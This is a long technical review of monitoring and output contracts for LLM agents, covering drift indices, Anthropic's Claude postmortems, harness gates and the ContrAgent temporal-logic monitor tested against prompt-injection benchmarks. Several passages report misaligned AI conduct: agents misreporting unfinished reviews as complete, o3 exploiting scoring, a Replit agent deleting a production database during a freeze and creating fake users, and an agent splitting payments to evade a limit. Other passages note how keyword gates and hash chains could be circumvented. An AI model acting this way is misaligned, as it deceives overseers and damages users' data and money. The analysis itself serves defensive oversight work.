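The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Software computes the index over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the index is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

A composite score reduces the number of tests and false alarms, but it can hide a serious change in one measure. If the payments agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts, the measure of argument values might drop to zero. Its weight is only a third of 0.25, so with everything else unchanged the index would still be about 0.92. Even if all three tool measures fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, which would not trigger the rule because it requires a value below 0.75. An operator with a single agent would also have to redistribute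 the weights, because coordination makes up a quarter of the index.

The alarm may also come too late. If the three windows don't overlap, the earliest possible alarm comes after 170 interactions, including the baseline, but Rath's median workflow had 127. Overlapping windows would allow an earlier alarm. Either way, a baseline of 20 interactions is short, as the calculation for 20 tool calls shows.

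### Simulated results

Rath reports that the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions and that semantic drift affected nearly half of the agents by 600 interactions. Drifted systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, versus 87.3% for stable ones, and needed a person to step in 0.98 times per task, versus 0.31.

All 847 workflows behind these results are simulated. The paper describes systems "modeled" with the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and correctness labels generated from the task specifications. The limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section makes clear that those months are simulated too. The results therefore follow from how Rath built the simulation and aren't evidence of how often deployed agents drift. The small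 p-values don't change this, because running a simulation more times can make them as small as desired.

Some of the figures also conflict. Rath reports a decline of 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100, and of 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, which is a total of 0.54 points over those two periods alone. Yet the category that declined most lost only 46% of its value over 500 interactions, so the whole index can't have lost more than that. The comparison of drifted and stable systems is also partly circular, because human intervention is one of the index's measures and systems with a low score will therefore tend to need more of it.

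The list of things to measure remains useful, and perhaps the remedies do too. Rath proposes three: summarising the agent's history every 50 turns, sending work to the more stable agents and resetting the others, and adding examples of good behaviour from the baseline period to the prompt. In the simulation, these reduced drift by 52%, 63% and 70% respectively. All three together reduced it by 81%, but used 23% more computation and increased the median completion time by 9%.

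Experience with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a reason to be careful with summaries. Codex summarises a conversation when it runs out of room and continues from the summary. The Codex team's evaluations confirmed that performance got worse with each such compaction in a session, and the team changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The quality of the summary seems to matter a great deal. In Şenol's experiment, replacing the history with a correct summary written by a solver kept accuracy 0.52–0.59 higher, but an ordinary agent has no solver to write one.

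Examples from the baseline can also reinforce faults that were already present. If the payments agent copied account numbers from emails in its first 20 interactions, those examples would teach it to keep doing so.

### Three faults in Claude, August 2025

The best public evidence of change across sessions comes from suppliers' accounts of their own faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that some of Claude's answers got worse in August and early September of that year because of faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. The models' weights did not change, and no agent drifted from its goal.

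| Fault | What went wrong | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; fix on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Server configuration | Unlikely tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in English answers or syntax errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | No figure |
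| Compiler | The system sometimes dropped the most probable next token | From 25–26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a bad session while others saw nothing wrong.

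The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024 and removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, in the operation that picks out the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), and it could depend on whether debugging tools were running.

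None of Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks or trial releases to small groups clearly showed the problem, and the company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change a benchmark result. The evaluations were noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

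A calculation with invented failure rates shows how little an average can change when some requests fail far more often than the rest. Suppose misrouted requests fail 20% of the time and all others 2%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.14%, and confirming the change would take about 154,000 scored answers in each window. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 4.9%, and about 625 per window would be enough. An engineer who compared the two groups of servers directly would need only about 44 scored answers from each, even with 0.8% misrouted. Anthropic handles far more than 154,000 requests, so the difficulty is in scoring the answers and thinking to group them by server.

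Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. Complaints had jumped on the day of the load-balancing change, but the team did not immediately connect the two.

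Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test is a small output contract. It catches Thai characters in an English answer the first time they appear and needs no baseline.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Seven months later, users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. This case is closer to what agent operators face, because the agent's behavior changed while the model behind the API stayed the same.

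- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
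- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Together with other prompt changes, this hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Again, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the faults. The memory bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers. After the cause was known, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

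The word limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Confirming a drop of that size, such as a fall in pass rate from 70% to 67%, would take about 3,800 independent tasks per version, or fewer if both versions ran on the same tasks.

The memory bug also had a side effect that is much easier to measure. It repeatedly invalidated stored input that Claude Code would otherwise have reused, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Operators often collect usage figures for billing, so they can detect a sudden rise in cost per session without a judge or an answer key, although the rise doesn't show what caused it.

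Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, measured the change from outside Anthropic by analysing more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls, TechRadar reported. Her team used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish, to flag cases where it gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026), the agent also moved from researching the code first to editing it first. Measuring the divergence between tool mixes can detect this kind of shift.

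Her data come from one company, and a daily count also rises when people give the agent more work. She dated the decline to around February, before the first of the changes Anthropic described, so those changes may not explain all of it. Still, a fixed rule gave her team a clear signal while Anthropic was struggling to separate complaints from noise. Counting how often an agent breaks a rule is probably the easiest way to measure drift, provided someone wrote the right rule in advance.

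The Codex investigation was less conclusive. Complaints had increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but the team saw no problem in its own use or in the product's main metrics, and it found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting more external tools to Codex, which may explain some of the change. Tibo singles out an improved feedback command as especially valuable because it let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

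Operators can do something similar by recording the model, prompt and tool versions with every session. They can then compare sessions by version, which takes far less data than detecting a small change in the overall average.

### What a comparison over time can miss

A company that set its baseline for Claude Code in mid-March 2026 would have recorded the lower reasoning effort as normal. Its monitor would have shown the agent as stable for weeks and might have raised an alarm on 7 April, when Anthropic restored the better setting. Planned changes, such as a new supplier portal or a different tool interface, can set off the same alarm. Staff can use a list of known changes to dismiss these alarms, but they could then miss a fault that starts on the day of a planned change.

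Some operators avoid outdated baselines by comparing each month with the one before. This works for sudden faults but can miss gradual ones. If the failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, it doubles from 2% to 4% in ten months, but confirming the first month's increase would take about 80,700 sessions per month. An operator with 1,140 sessions a month would probably miss most of the monthly increases, but would have an 80% chance of detecting the total rise by comparing the tenth month with the original baseline.

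*Sequential statistical inference* notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or face inputs that adapt to them, and that after a real shift an operator may have to rebuild the old guarantees. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to compare recent sessions with both last month's and a fixed reference, and to replace the reference only after someone has reviewed the agent's current behaviour.

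No choice of baseline helps with a single disastrous action. In the CUSUM example, each failure adds 0.97 to the score and the alarm goes off at 5, so a score starting from zero takes at least six failures to trigger it. If the first failure is a payment of €184,000 instead of €1,840, the score still rises by only 0.97. Weighting failures by amount would trigger the alarm on that first payment, but only after someone had recognised it as a failure.

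## An enterprise agent whose answers must pass checks in code

An output contract can stop even the first bad payment, but how much it stops depends on what it demands. Suppose the agent that pays Alder Print ends its run with this report:

`{"supplier": "Alder Print", "amount_eur": 1480, "status": "paid"}`

A contract can test the report at four levels:

1. **Valid format.** The report is in JSON, a text format of named fields that software can read. It has all three required fields, and each has the right type.
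2. **Valid values.** The supplier is in the register, the amount is positive, and "paid" is a status the company uses.
3. **Agreement with a source.** The invoice is for €1,840, so the agent has swapped two digits.
4. **Proof of the work.** The ledger contains no payment to Alder Print.

The report passes the first two levels even though it is false in two ways. Correcting the amount would let it pass the third level, but the report would still be false because the invoice is unpaid.

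### What a schema can enforce

A JSON schema is a written description of the fields, types and values that an output may have. Software can check an output against the schema afterwards or enforce the schema while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. At each step *t*, the model assigns a probability *p_t*(*v*) to every possible next token *v*. The software works out the set *V_t* of tokens that keep the output valid, rules out all others and rescales the rest:

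*q_t*(*v*) = *p_t*(*v*) / Σ_{*u* ∈ *V_t*} *p_t*(*u*) if *v* is in *V_t*, and 0 otherwise

After the field name "amount_eur", the decoder allows only tokens that can form a number. The model cannot write "about €1,840", but it can still write the wrong number, such as 1480. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a schema's wording can also affect the answer, because the model writes each field's name before its value.

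Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small open models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79–100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model, but all outputs did with either of two constrained decoding tools. The faster tool, XGrammar, prepared a schema in 4–8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%.

The constraint fixed type errors, such as a price written as "$4.98" where the schema required a number, but it could not correct a model's misunderstanding of the task. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model only ever called the search tool. The schema allowed this because it required just one call or more. Another model made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

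Larger models write valid calls more often, so a schema helps them less. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the Llama and Mistral models already produced valid tool calls every time, and adding a schema left their accuracy unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, a schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.5 points. A schema may hurt very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out its arithmetic, and a rigid schema can interfere with that.

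### An investment-briefing agent

The third level, agreement with a source, needs software that specifies which sources count. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, describe such software for an agent that answers investors' questions about five Korean corporate groups (Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor, LG and Hanwha). They built a prototype during a ten-week course on AI leadership, then reconstructed it using public data on 25 listed companies. Prototypes of this kind state most of their rules in the prompt. The reconstruction moves those rules into a harness, the code that surrounds the model.

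The harness first registers each source, such as a company's annual filing, and records where it came from. It then extracts the text and proposes statements that an answer might use. The agent can use a statement only after promotion, which ties it to one source, one company and a rule for its use. For example, the system promoted the statement that Samsung Electronics had revenue of 300.9 trillion won and operating income of 32.7 trillion won in 2024. The system has 113 such statements.

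When a question arrives, code identifies the company, selects a few claims about it and plans the answer. The model only phrases the answer. If its reply is invalid, a template fills in the claims instead. The harness enforces five kinds of rule:

| Rule | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Source grounding | The answer rests on promoted claims from registered sources |
| Entity routing | Every claim belongs to the company in question, not to another company in its group |
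| Trace completeness | The trace records the route, sources, claims and checks behind the answer |
| Output hygiene | The answer has working source links and no internal identifiers or raw trace records |
| Recommendation language | The answer contains no instruction to buy or sell and no target price |

Code chooses the sources and the claims, so the model has little of the freedom that defines an agent. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but the design would be hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own next steps.

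### Thirty questions and seven faults

Ahn and Kim first ran 30 fixed scenarios, with five questions about single companies and one comparison for each group. All 30 passed every check, and all 109 expected references to claims led to a promoted claim. The template wrote every answer without a language model. The scenarios also predetermined which claims the system would select, so the perfect score on references was almost guaranteed.

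A test like this is useful for catching regressions, because it will fail if a developer changes the routing code and a Samsung question then returns an SK claim. The test cannot show how the system would handle questions that its designers did not write. Even if the 30 questions were a random sample from real users, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The paper also does not test whether the promoted claims are correct or whether the briefings help an investor.

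To show that invalid scenarios fail the checks, Ahn and Kim made seven copies of one valid scenario and broke one thing in each. In one copy they removed an expected claim, and in another they replaced a link with the text "not-a-valid-url". The checks caught all seven faults, and each fault triggered only the check meant for it. But these are exactly the faults the checks are designed to detect, and a working link to the wrong year's filing would have been a harder test.

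### Changing the model and removing the gate

Next, Ahn and Kim let three models from 2025 phrase the answers, with three runs of each scenario per model.

| Model | Valid reply at first attempt | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 of 90 | 62 of 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 of 90 | 59 of 90 |

The paper instead stresses that the checks owned by the code passed in all 270 runs. The model could hardly have made three of them fail, because code writes the trace, attaches the source links and generates the follow-up questions. The other two, which cover leaks and recommendation language, do depend on the model's words, but none of the 30 questions was designed to provoke a violation.

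At least one check failed in 72 runs. In about half of these, the template had replaced an invalid or missing reply, so the user may still have received a sound answer. In the rest, the reply passed the gate but failed a later check because it lacked an expected claim or other required content. The harness recorded these later failures without replacing the answer. Exactly 12 of each model's runs failed at this stage, as would happen if the same four scenarios failed in all three repeats for every model. If so, the fault may lie in the scenarios or the checks.

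The most informative experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and varied only the enforcement. It added ten adversarial questions, five asking for a target price and a decision to buy or sell, and five asking for the system's internal records. The experiment ran each of the 40 questions three times under each condition.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the user | Ordinary questions refused | Adversarial questions blocked | Useful answers |
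|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 0 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 | 120 of 120 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate output filter | 0 | 4 of 90 | 28 of 30 | 88 of 120 |

With the rules only in the prompt, the model broke them in all 30 adversarial runs and in none of the 90 ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the gate mattered for this model and these two kinds of request. A current model might obey the prompt more often. Users might also find other ways around the gate. It looks for phrasing such as "buy", "sell" and "target price", so a recommendation in subtler words might pass.

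The harness did better than the filter because, when it rejected a reply, it could send a plain answer that the template built from the same claims. The filter could only edit or refuse. A filter with the same template might have done just as well. For a payment agent, an equivalent fallback would be to save the payment as a draft for a person to approve.

### Fifty-two incidents

Tests on one reconstructed system can't show how many real failures such checks would stop. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) instead collect failures that have already happened. They argue that the harness should block dangerous actions before they run and refuse to accept a task as complete without evidence.

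Their survey covers 52 incidents reported between March 2016 and January 2026, drawn from research papers, security reports, news stories and public databases. For each incident, they judged whether working safeguards around the model could have prevented it. They classified 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing program CICERO, mainly to the system's own goals.

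These figures are judgements made in hindsight. Naming the rule that would have stopped a known accident is much easier than writing it beforehand, and the survey does not count the harmless actions the same rules would have blocked. Failures that nobody stopped are also more likely to be reported publicly. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident.

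### False claims of completion

Ng and colleagues also collected 31 undisputed cases in which a system claimed its work was correct or complete when it was not, plus one disputed case. Each case had to be real, dated and public, with a claim of success, known facts that contradicted it, and two independent sources. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

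For each case, the audit recorded the least evidence that would have exposed the false claim. Counting the disputed case, this was a citation lookup in eight cases, a captured log in eight, a test run in seven, a person's approval in five, a check of an outside system in three and a screenshot in one. The collection contains only false claims by definition, so the audit does not estimate how common they are.

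Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this for 12 models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files that fitted within each model's input limit, then checked the recorded tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

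In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The rates come from five long review tasks and may differ for other work, but they are a good reason not to accept an agent's report as proof that the work is complete.

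An operator could turn this measurement into a contract by requiring the agent to list the files it has read and comparing the list with the trace. Similar simple checks could catch other false claims. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found agents that looked up information, changed nothing and then reported success. If a task requires a change, code can reject any run with no call that could make one.

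### Evidence that someone can check again

Ng and colleagues' argument centers on the difference between what an agent reports and independent evidence. They call evidence hard if a fixed procedure can test it against something outside the agent, without relying on the model's reasoning. A ledger entry is hard evidence of a payment. The agent's message that it has paid is soft evidence, even if it explains at length how it did so.

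For a bug fix, their contract would require four pieces of evidence: the change to the file, the command that ran the tests, the test results, and an identifier tying the results to that exact change. The harness would reject the work if any were missing. Of 12 public systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 recorded tool outputs and nine recorded file changes, but only two, a benchmark and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, documented a gate that used such evidence to accept or reject the work.

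They also propose to protect the trace with hashes, short codes that are computed from data and change if the data changes. Each event's hash would depend on the previous one, so editing an old event would invalidate every later hash. This only partly addresses the lack of protection in most of the provenance systems described earlier, because someone who controls the whole log can recompute the later hashes. An auditor therefore also needs a copy of a recent hash stored elsewhere.

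Checks that require evidence of completion run too late to prevent some harm. In one incident, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database during a change freeze and created 4,000 fake users. A completion check could have rejected the agent's report of its work, but only a permission rule or an isolated test environment could have protected the data.

### Training and rules

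Ng and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on training alone. Training rewards a learned approximation of what people want, and a model can learn to exploit the difference. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on a set of research tasks. Training also uses a limited set of examples, while users and attackers can send anything. It is a single layer of defence, which attackers can sometimes remove by training an open model further. A trained model's account of its own behaviour is also unreliable. By contrast, a rule that payments need approval works the same way whatever the model has learned.

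A contract covers only what someone thought to specify. If nobody wrote a rule against paying three weeks early, only the model's judgement can prevent it. Ng and colleagues concede part of this. Their contract constrains actions and submissions, not goals, and evidence requirements exist today only for tasks with an agreed standard of correctness. For open-ended work, they would require a person to approve any action that can't safely be repeated. That is a weak safeguard if people approve nearly everything, as users of Claude Code do.

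They also argue that when an agent games a rule, the violation is visible and developers can fix the rule within hours. This is plausible when the agent breaks the rule, but less so when it satisfies the wording and defeats the purpose, because the harness then records a pass. For example, an agent that splits a €1,840 payment into two of €920 never exceeds the €1,000 limit. Training a model to be less inclined to look for such gaps is therefore valuable even with a good contract, and the paper's evidence does not show otherwise.

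### Provenance and verdicts in one record

When a contract fails, someone has to find out why. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a format for this called the Message-Action Trace. It stores one record for each step:

*r_t* = ⟨*t*, *i_t*, role(*i_t*), *ŝ_t*, *a_t*, *o_{t+1}*, prov_*t*, *I_t*, verdict_*t*⟩

The record holds the step number *t*, the acting agent *i_t* and its role, a filtered summary of the system's state *ŝ_t*, the action *a_t*, and the result *o_{t+1}*. prov_*t* contains provenance links, each with two endpoints and a type such as "supports" or "derived from". *I_t* is the set of contracts that apply to this kind of action. The verdict records whether the step passed, which contracts it broke, how serious the violation was and how the system responded.

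Suppose the payment agent mistakenly believes that Ana, the finance manager, has approved the Alder Print invoice:

| Step | Action | Provenance link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoice | Text returned by the mailbox | Pass |
| 2 | Saves a note that Ana has approved it | None | Pass, because no contract covers notes |
| 3 | Proposes a payment of €1,840 | Approval derived from the note | Fail, no approval on record; payment blocked |
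| 4 | Reports that it has paid | None | Fail, no payment in the ledger |

The software finds the first violation by taking the lowest step number with a failed verdict, here step 3. The mistake itself happened at step 2. The investigator can trace it by following the provenance link from the payment back to the note, which has no source. This requires both the verdicts, to identify the starting step, and the provenance graph, to trace back from it.

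The format also lets software split the final answer into single claims and calculate the fraction that lack supporting evidence. A second measure counts only the unsupported claims that later steps relied on, which are often more dangerous. Deciding whether evidence supports a claim may still require an LLM judge.

Developers can also turn each failure into a test. The system saves the random seed, the tool results and any deliberately injected faults, so developers can replay the run after changing a prompt or a rule. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported any experiments, so the overhead of keeping these records and the accuracy of the links are unknown.

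### Bad answers that pass

A real citation may not support the claim beside it. Samsung's filing supports the figures for revenue and operating income, but a model could add that higher memory prices caused the profit and cite the same filing. Checking that the link works would not catch this error. Ahn and Kim cite an evaluation of generative search engines in which fluent answers often cited sources that did not support them. A person or an LLM judge has to compare the sentence with the source to catch such errors.

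A passing test may check the wrong thing. Ng and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which 7.8% of the fixes that had seemed correct failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests. The original results were hard evidence in Ng and colleagues' sense, because anyone could rerun the tests and get the same result, but they showed only that the fixes passed those tests, not that the bugs were gone. Similarly, an agent could satisfy a contract based on the file-review measure by printing one line of every file.

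Advice can also be poor when every required part is present and accurate. The briefing agent's answers must include an interpretation, supporting signals, risks or contradictions, source links and follow-up questions. A briefing could list four true signals in a company's favour, mention one trivial risk and omit the company's debts. Every figure would match a filing and the briefing would not tell anyone to buy, but an investor might still buy the shares because of it.

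## ContrAgent: rules about the order of tool calls

The investment-briefing harness checks a finished answer, but many company rules concern the order of an agent's actions. A customer-service agent may look up a purchase, check the refund policy and then issue a refund. If it issues the refund before checking the policy, it still makes the same three calls with the same arguments. A monitor that examines one call at a time would therefore miss the mistake.

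*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a benchmark of simulated customer service. The shop's policy required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. When a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number, the agent looked up the order and revealed its details without first confirming the customer's identity. A second language model was checking the agent's calls against the written policy, but it allowed the lookup.

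A monitor can catch such errors reliably only if it keeps track of what has already happened. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor from September that does this with contracts written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. ContrAgent's code derives from software by Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work, so they may have a commercial interest in the results.

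### Assumptions and guarantees

A ContrAgent contract has two parts. The assumption covers what the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The guarantee covers what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent refunds only authorised amounts.

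As in Meyer's design by contract, this split determines which side is at fault. If the policy service breaks the assumption, the agent is not to blame. During a live run, the monitor can block an event that breaks either part. It can also withhold a bad tool result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool did to produce it.

The formulas consist of simple tests that code can decide, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. Four operators place these tests in time, where each step is one action by the agent:

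- X *p* means that *p* is true at the next step.
- F *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
- G *p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and that *q* does become true.

The rule "no refund before a policy check" is then

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The first half requires the agent to make no refund until it has checked the policy. The second half allows sessions with no refund at all, which would otherwise need a policy check too. Another of the paper's examples limits the amount:

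G(refund → amount ≤ $42)

A developer can write these formulas by hand or let a language model draft them from a policy document. The software then translates each draft back into English for a person to review. It also checks for conflicting rules, such as one that allows at most five calls to a tool and another that requires more than seven.

### The refund rule as states

ContrAgent compiles each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. The two refund rules together need three states. The table shows which state each event leads to.

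| Current state | Policy check | Refund up to $42 | Refund above $42 | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Checked | Violated | Violated | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Violated | Checked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here are the same three calls in a good order and a bad one:

| Step | Good trace | State | Bad trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
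| 1 | Look up order | Unchecked | Look up order | Unchecked |
| 2 | Check policy | Checked | Refund $40 | Violated |
| 3 | Refund $40 | Checked | Check policy | Violated |

No event leads out of the Violated state, so this is a hard constraint, whereas a soft constraint would give the agent a chance to recover. If ContrAgent replays a recorded trace, it reports the violation at step 2. In a live run, it rejects the refund before the tool executes and removes the attempt from the trace, which returns the automaton to Unchecked. It then tells the model to check the policy first, and the agent can do so and retry the refund.

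This rule has gaps. A refund passes even if the policy check came back negative or concerned a different order, because the formula only requires that the agent made the call. A developer can close both gaps with ContrAgent's tests for a tool's result and for whether two values match. Ten refunds of $40 in a row would also pass. A limit on the number of refunds would stop that, but the published list of tests doesn't include one that keeps a running total of money.

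Two earlier systems closely resemble ContrAgent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers attach tests and a response to an event. For example, a developer can require the user's confirmation before a transfer to someone outside the user's family. AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe code runs, but in those tests the researchers played the user who inspected the code, and they were probably more careful than a real user. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, checks temporal rules while the model is writing a call and makes it write another if the first would break a rule. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance on customer-service tasks from 77.4% to 100% and its completion rate from 71.8% to 75.2%. Compliance reached 100% by design, because Agent-C releases only calls that comply with the rules as written.

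### Results on four benchmarks

ContrAgent's only live test used SOPBench, which gives an agent written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused | Extra time per task |
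|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| LLM judge on every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The 32% figure is weak evidence about obedience, since that model never saw the rules. The comparison with the model that had the rules in its prompt is more useful. That model refused too often, and for procedures with ten or more constraints it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. However, ContrAgent had an advantage because SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured constraints, which are much easier to compile than the prose procedures of an ordinary company.

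The same contracts did worse on recorded runs, catching about 75% of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench traces from various models. Xiao and colleagues blame missing rules for the rest, but they don't explain why the live result was so much better. False alarms were rare, occurring on less than 1% of safe traces for 19 of 23 models and at most 4.5% for the others. If 1% of an agent's runs were unsafe, and a monitor caught 75% of them with false alarms on 0.5% of safe runs, about 60% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 6% for ProvenanceGuard on different tasks.

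The researchers replayed recorded runs from 22 models on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark used to test Fides. ContrAgent treated a recipient or other target as suspicious if it had first appeared in a tool's output and the task had no legitimate use for it. This cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless tasks. But ContrAgent identified legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. A second version cut the share to 1.7%, but it learned its rules from the same attacks it was tested on, so that figure doesn't measure how well it would stop new ones.

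With GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of harmless tasks. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools did better, with 6.84% of attacks successful and the same share of tasks completed, but it added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, such as those that made the agent give a false answer, involved no harmful tool call.

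The third benchmark, R-Judge, contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe records. Its F1 score, which combines the 87% and 97% figures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. A judge based on Gemini 2 that could consult earlier cases scored higher than ContrAgent. The records ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of their meaning, not because of an incorrect procedure.

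The last test applied 37 rules to recorded customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, which normally scores only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25–60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the area, but at least one attempt at each of those tasks broke a rule. The main cause was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model completed 59% of retail tasks correctly and without violations in every attempt, almost the same as its ordinary score of 59.6%. More worryingly, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful telecom runs. τ²-bench has no independent labels for procedural violations, so the test couldn't measure how accurate the rules were.

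Across the benchmarks, the median check took between 0.04 and 0.6 milliseconds, so most of the extra 0.135 seconds per SOPBench task probably came from the agent's additional turns after a block. The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may need the monitor less often. In the SOPBench sample, GPT-5 produced 14 unsafe traces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 417.

### Stopping a payment and making one happen

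All the refund rules above are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If an agent breaks one, it does so at a particular step, and nothing it does later can repair the trace. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. An example is a rule that the agent must send a confirmation after every refund:

G(refund → F confirmation)

No unfinished trace, however long, can break this rule, because the agent might still send the confirmation at the next step.

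Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program and halting it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, according to Basin's (2012) summary of the result. Halting a program prevents its next action, but can't make it take an action it would never have taken.

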